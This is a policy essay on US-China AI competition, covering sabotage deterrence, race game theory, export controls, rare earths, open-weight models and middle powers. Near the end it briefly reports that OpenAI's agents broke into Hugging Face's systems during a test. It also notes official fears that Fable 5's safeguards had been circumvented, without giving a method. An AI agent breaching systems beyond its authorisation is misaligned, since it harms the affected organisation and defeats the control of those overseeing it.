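RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible at all. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Spreading the work across more sites would make sabotage even harder. If an attacker had to disable ten separate data centres and had an 80 percent chance with each, it would succeed only about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10).

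Supporters of MAIM could answer that an attacker doesn't need to destroy everything. A follower six months behind would gain a lot from a six-month delay, and corrupting one important training run might achieve that. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that experts generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and that only the highest level would stop a determined major power. But the paper also predicts that laboratories will use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses. If covert sabotage stopped working as a result, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes.

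Detection is a bigger problem. Mazarr points out that superintelligence would probably emerge through many small steps, so there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that waited for certainty might act too late, since a rival that had already succeeded could perhaps prevent the attack, while acting early might start a war over a project that would have failed.

Deterrence would also get harder with time. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a given model, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that going beyond today's frontier will eventually not require large data centres. MAIM could therefore slow AI down for a while but probably not stop it. It would also work only if both governments believed in the theory. If Washington didn't expect Beijing to see a training run as a threat to China's survival, MAIM would not deter Washington from starting one.

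Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War was relatively stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, each side threatens to attack first, based on evidence it may have misread. He warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less dismissive of MAIM, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war and they can't tell which of the two would be more dangerous. If deterrence gave governments and researchers a few more years, they could use the time to make AI safer. MAIM explains fairly convincingly why a frightened government might sabotage its rival, but it is much less convincing as a way to keep the peace for long. Mazarr finds little sign that leaders on either side think in these terms yet.

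### Why states might race anyway

If losing control of AI could ruin every country, one might expect governments to slow down as the danger grew. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a formal model to argue that they might not. Two states compete to deploy AGI, and the first gets a prize worth *V* after investing *I*. The probability that the AGI is safe is π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. In the simplest version, the loser gets none of the prize:

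payoff for going first = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

payoff for coming second = −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state goes first if *V* is greater than *I* ÷ π, however bad the catastrophe would be. In the table, *I* is 1 and π is 0.9.

| The state deploys when | Prize needed if *D* is 100 | Prize needed if *D* is 1,000 |
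|---|---|---|
| Going first beats coming second | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| It expects a net gain for itself | 12.2 | 112.2 |
| It expects a net gain for both states together | 23.3 | 223.3 |

For any prize between 1.1 and 12.2 in the middle column, a state would deploy despite expecting a loss, because it would expect to lose more by coming second. This range is the model's "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes the region larger without discouraging any state from deploying. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that doesn't attack can normally expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to attack.

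A state that believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has even more reason to deploy it. If a state thought its AGI had a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's had 89 percent, that one-point difference would be worth 1 when *D* is 100. That is enough to cover the whole investment, so the state would be willing to deploy for almost no prize. Several heads of AI companies have justified their haste by claiming to be more responsible than their competitors.

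The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The two states are identical except in that last example, they suffer equally from a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. The most important assumption is that if one state waits, the other deploys at the same moment with equally unsafe AI, so waiting can't prevent the catastrophe. If both states could wait, they would have more time for safety research, and the danger would fall for both.

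RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) allows for that possibility by letting both states choose before the race starts. It finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the advantage of being first, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back then has no reason to race. The two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether fear of catastrophe helps, mainly because only RAND's starts before the race is under way.

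Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think the race is avoidable. They begin with the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. They reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control. They reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring dominance. The payoffs to one state become:

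| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

The paper's better argument is that a state's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. The United States would then get a payoff of 1 by racing. It would get 3 by holding back if China also held back, and 0 if China raced anyway. Restraint would be the better choice as long as the chance of China racing anyway was below two-thirds. The paper's numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, so two-thirds isn't an estimate, but the example shows that the two sides disagree about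 whether Beijing will race regardless or is mostly reacting to Washington. The argument is worth taking seriously only in the second case.

The evidence on whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act as if it is, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American actors have created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed exports of powerful chips to China. The Jamestown Foundation reads Beijing's plans differently, and a secret programme would not show up in public speeches. China could also want to race but appear not to because it is short of chips.

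Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead would give the United States bargaining power and time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that this requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then to accept American terms. It also requires an American government that would actually use its lead to work on safety.

### Riding out the transition

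A state could instead try to ensure it can survive whatever its rival does. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. The name recalls nuclear forces that can ride out an attack and still retaliate. Washington would make its AI industry harder to disable and prepare defences against new military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The strategy's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on knowing when AGI will arrive or who will build it.

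Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Both countries would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would watch the other's progress closely. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling far behind. It would also disperse and defend its data centres, protect power and water systems, and train people to cope when those systems fail.

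In the earlier formula, these measures reduce *q*, the chance that an attack works, and also *p*, because a country with strong defences is harder to dominate. If both countries took them, neither would gain much from attacking. It would be more dangerous if only the leader took them. If China could no longer sabotage American data centres, it would have one less way to stop an American bid for dominance, and it might be tempted to act before the defences were finished.

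Mazarr's plan also depends on AI arriving gradually and unevenly. Recent models are uneven, since they are much better at hacking than at physical work. Gradual arrival looks less certain after METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. If progress jumped suddenly, a pledge not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Strong defences would still be useful then, so there is good reason to build them first.

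### Bargaining over the lead

A rival might not need to stop the leader if it expects a decent share of the benefits. In the race model, if the second state gets 40 percent of the prize instead of nothing, the prize needed to make going first worthwhile rises from 1.1 to 5.6. When *D* is 100, the loser would have to get about 48 percent to remove the suicide region, so that both states wait until deployment is good for them jointly. The states could agree to such a share in a treaty with a "windfall clause", which shares out the profits from AGI.

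A confident leader seems unlikely to agree to give away almost half of its gains, and a worried follower seems unlikely to trust it to do so. But a follower can get a share without a treaty. Open-weight models already spread some of the benefits of AI to countries that didn't build them, so they may reduce both the leader's advantage and the pressure to race.

The model's other remedy is to make a state that deploys uncertified AGI forfeit a deposit. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss from the catastrophe, which is impossible, according to the paper, if the catastrophe is global ruin. A smaller deposit would still discourage some recklessness if somebody could make a powerful government pay it.

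Any agreement to slow down would need verification, such as monitoring of AI chips and independent safety audits. Reliable inspections could calm a leader by showing that its rival was far behind. Near the end of a race, though, they could show a follower that it was about to lose and provoke a last, unsafe sprint. An AI agreement that froze both countries at their current levels would leave the leader ahead, giving Beijing much the same complaint that Moscow had about the Baruch Plan.

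Narrower agreements are easier to reach. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledge did not provide for inspections, but it required little of either side, and each had its own reasons to keep it. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if more ambitious plans fail, because it would improve the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it. The two governments would have to choose the topics carefully, since some safety research also makes models more capable.

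Chinese officials usually say that an AI race should be avoided. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that disorderly competition between countries could turn AI into a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and said the technology risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

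These statements are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead. A country that is behind benefits when everyone slows down and shares, and Beijing still aims to lead the world in AI. But the same self-interest could make Beijing willing to make a deal while it trails, and Washington would have more to offer while it still leads.

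## Which other countries gain or lose

Most countries will never build a frontier model, so they will have to get AI from the United States, China or both. A US lead too small to force concessions from Beijing might still give Washington influence over Brazil or Indonesia. China could also gain influence without catching up, by supplying models, networks and materials that other countries need.

### How supply becomes power

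Some of this influence works without coercion. Engineers tend to keep using the software they learned on, and countries that adopt a supplier's technical standards find it easier to buy more of that supplier's equipment. For example, the United States has opened the whole 6 GHz radio band to Wi-Fi, while China has given the upper part to mobile networks. In 2025 Brazil, India and several EU countries signalled that they would follow China, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. Chinese companies can then sell them equipment designed for the Chinese market, including equipment for factories with many connected robots. This commercial advantage is worth a lot of money, but it doesn't give Beijing the power to shut that equipment down.

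The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a harsher kind of influence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 11 attacks, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, which helped push Iran into the 2015 nuclear deal.

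A threat to cut off supply is only as strong as the customer's difficulty in replacing it:

| What a country uses | After a cut-off | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model over the internet | Stops at once | Days or weeks, if a rival sells a similar one |
| Chips it has already bought | Keep working but become outdated | Years, without another supplier |
| Open-weight model on its own computers | Keeps working, with no new versions from that maker | Days or weeks |
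| Rare-earth magnets | Factories run until stocks are gone | About eight years to open a new mine |

The eight years is the International Energy Agency's average for mines outside China, and the other times are rough.

The clearest case of a cut-off in AI came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Washington apparently feared that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so the order wasn't an attempt to coerce anyone. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's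 advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut off their access to an American model within hours. But most could switch to a different model, and the episode gave them a reason to keep one that nobody could take away. A supplier can lose more influence than it gains by cutting off customers who have alternatives.

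### Chips and rare earths

Advanced chips fit Farrell and Newman's theory much better. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. All three depend on American technology, which gives Washington legal authority over what they sell.

The United States has used its export-control authority on third countries as well as on China. Huawei tried to export small numbers of its AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group says the efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash. Huawei's product was also worse, since its flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing. In November 2026 Washington began requiring new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and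 Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres.

China's strongest chokepoint is rare earths, a group of metals used in the small, powerful magnets inside robots, missiles and electric cars. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. That October it announced much broader controls, which would have covered magnets made abroad with as little as 0.1 percent Chinese dysprosium or terbium. Since nearly all such magnets contain one of these metals and China refines almost all of the supply, Beijing could have claimed authority over electronics factories almost anywhere.

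China never had to enforce the rare-earth export controls it announced in October. Within weeks, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. The deal also covered tariffs, so rare earths weren't the only reason for it. Still, this is a rare case of a country using technology to force a rival to change its policy, and China did it while behind in AI.

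China has maintained the threat of new rare earth controls by renewing the truce for short periods. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The truce never covered the licences of April 2025 (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

Restricting exports of critical minerals or chip machinery weakens a country's leverage over time, because it pushes buyers to develop other supplies. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan paid for a mine and refinery elsewhere and cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that Washington has signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals.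 Chinese makers of chip machinery are growing by 36 percent a year, while the largest foreign ones are slowly losing sales in China. But a new mine can take eight years to open, which is too slow to help in a near-term crisis, so China and the United States will probably each keep much of their leverage until at least 2030.

### American services and Chinese downloads

American companies mostly export chips, cloud computing and access to closed models, while Chinese companies give away models and sell the phones, networks and machines that might run them. Which country is ahead depends on what one counts:

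| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Model downloads from Hugging Face, 2025 | 1.6 billion (31%) | More than 2 billion (41%) |
| Tokens handled by the nine most-used models on OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 | 19 trillion | 111 trillion |
| Largest share of OpenRouter spending on writing software | 22% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 10% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Spending on data centres, 2025 | 10 for every 1 in China | |

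Hugging Face is a website where developers share models. The download figures and the ratio of spending on data centres come from Rhodium Group. The token counts come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026), which warns that they exclude everyone who buys directly from a laboratory or a cloud company. This probably lowers the American total most. The spending shares come from 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on a Chinese state news site that had no obvious reason to favour Claude. Together the figures suggest that Chinese models do most of the cheap, high-volume work on OpenRouter, while American models earn more from difficult tasks.

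The US government wants to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software abroad. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that its export programme received 78 applications, three times as many as expected, and chose 33 groups of companies. These groups get priority when officials review their exports. *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it would add little to American influence, even if sales were large.

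### Influence without a switch

Open-weight models spread quickly because anyone can adapt them. Developers had made more than 100,000 versions of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026, according to the USCC. A ministry or bank that builds its software around Qwen will probably consider Alibaba's next model first. Its software may also inherit Qwen's behaviors, such as avoiding subjects that Beijing censors, unless its engineers remove them through further training.

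But a company that publishes a model's parameters gives up both of Farrell and Newman's powers, because it can't delete the copies or see what people do with a model that runs on their own computers. By contrast, Anthropic requires customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days to check for misuse, and it can close an account at any time. The American government could use both powers through the company.

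In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face first tried to use closed models to respond, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to contain the attack. Z.ai gained good publicity but no leverage over Hugging Face, which ran the model on its own machines.

A Chinese laboratory could still refuse to publish its next model, and some already use stricter licences that require large commercial users to negotiate. Withholding models would be a greater threat if models kept improving quickly and nobody else published good ones. For now, a user who lost access to new versions of Qwen could switch to DeepSeek or Kimi. To cut off foreign users, Beijing would have to coordinate all its laboratories, and it would lose the popularity that openness had won.

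China would have more power over countries that also depended on its cloud services and chips, and Rhodium Group expects Beijing to seek that dependence. China's chip shortage makes this difficult before 2030. It is further ahead in telecommunications, where Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 since 2018. Replacing thousands of radio masts is also harder for a country than downloading another AI model.

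### The makers of scarce parts

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan earn a great deal from the AI boom, whichever American laboratory wins. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them working. Japan supplies machinery and the light-sensitive chemicals that chipmakers use to print circuits.

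The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could in theory stop the American AI build-out, but they are unlikely to try. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are American allies, Taiwan depends on American weapons, and ASML's machines contain American parts. Washington pressures these countries more often than the reverse. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from maintaining advanced chipmaking machines already in China. Those companies would lose Chinese business, and China could retaliate by withholding metals they need.

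Taiwan has the most to lose if the United States succeeds in moving advanced chip production to its own soil. Each factory that TSMC opens in Arizona makes American chip supplies safer, but it also gives the United States less reason to defend the island. South Korea's position looks more secure, at least until Chinese companies can make large quantities of the high-bandwidth memory it supplies.

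### The Gulf, India, Europe and the rest

The Gulf states have money, energy and land for data centres. Under a deal announced in November 2026, Qatar can receive up to 300,000 advanced American chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). American companies will operate up to 200,000 of them in Qatar, and US officials will monitor security at the sites. Qatar's allowance is large for a small country but only a twentieth of the 6 million Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in a single year. The deal gives Qatar computing power and a closer tie to Washington, but it also gives Washington a new way to put pressure on Qatar. The war with Iran is a further risk, since Qatar's gas exports normally leave through the Strait of Hormuz.

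India can bargain with both the United States and China because its market is large enough to give foreign suppliers a reason to offer good terms. Companies have announced almost 20 gigawatts of AI data centres there since 2025, though they may not build them all. India follows China on the 6 GHz band but increasingly buys network equipment from China's competitors.

The EU is rich but has little control over AI. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe has 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. They fear it will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic marginalisation. When Washington cut off access to Fable 5, the European Commission could do little beyond saying that such measures should not discriminate against international partners. VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive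 Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* cites Reuters for the Commission's response. ASML is Europe's strongest source of leverage, but withholding its machines would hurt TSMC, on which European companies also depend.

Poorer countries have less leverage. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Open-weight models are most valuable to these countries because companies can't take away a model that a government has already downloaded. But the government still needs chips, electricity and engineers to run it.

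### Can middle powers prosper by adopting AI?

The hopeful argument applies Ding's theory of diffusion to middle powers. South Korea, for example, grew rich on technologies that others had pioneered. Chinese models are cheap and, by Brookings' estimate, offer about 90 percent of the capability of American ones, so competition between suppliers matters more to a middle power than having its own frontier model. Suppose AI raises a country's output by 10 percent. The country keeps 8 percent if competing suppliers charge a fifth of that gain, but only 2 percent if a single supplier charges four-fifths. Free models therefore help even countries that prefer American ones, by limiting what American companies can charge.

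Segal sets out the opposing case. If frontier models keep needing enormous sums of money and computing power, and can also speed up their own development, the gap could widen until middle powers "will never be able to catch up". The leaders might also stop selling their best systems. The restrictions of June 2026 were brief, but they showed that Washington was willing to decide which foreigners could use a powerful model.

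Both arguments could be right, because one is mainly about wealth and the other about power. A country could become much richer by using year-old AI and still lose influence over the United States or China. The loss would be more serious if a year-old model couldn't protect the country's networks from attacks by the newest one. The hopeful argument currently has more evidence, since good models are cheap and widely available. It would be much weaker if the laboratories automated their research and governments restricted the results.

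### What North Korea gained from bombs and hacking

North Korea's experience with nuclear weapons is evidence against the view that AI will matter most to small states. The country first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and now has dozens of warheads. Its leaders often point to Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown and killed in 2011 after NATO intervened against him. Nuclear weapons probably make a similar fate much less likely for Kim Jong Un, though North Korean artillery within range of Seoul already deterred an invasion before 2006. Nuclear weapons have been much less useful for forcing concessions from other countries. Kim got summits with President Trump in 2018 and 2019, but not the sanctions relief he wanted.

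North Korea has made money from cyberattacks. UN experts reported in 2024 that they were investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, an amount equal to roughly 5 percent of the country's annual output of about $30 billion. Theft doesn't depend on the victim giving in, so it avoids the main weakness of using cyberattacks as threats.

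AI could make North Korea's hackers more productive. The country can download Chinese open-weight models and would need only a few smuggled servers to run one. Cryptocurrency exchanges can also use AI to defend themselves, so the thefts may not keep growing. But no AI that North Korea could obtain today would protect it from invasion as well as its nuclear weapons do.

Most small states face no serious threat of invasion, and a nuclear programme would bring them sanctions and enormous costs. Vietnam or Kenya would probably gain far more from using AI in offices, clinics and farms than from nuclear weapons, even if all its AI models came from abroad.
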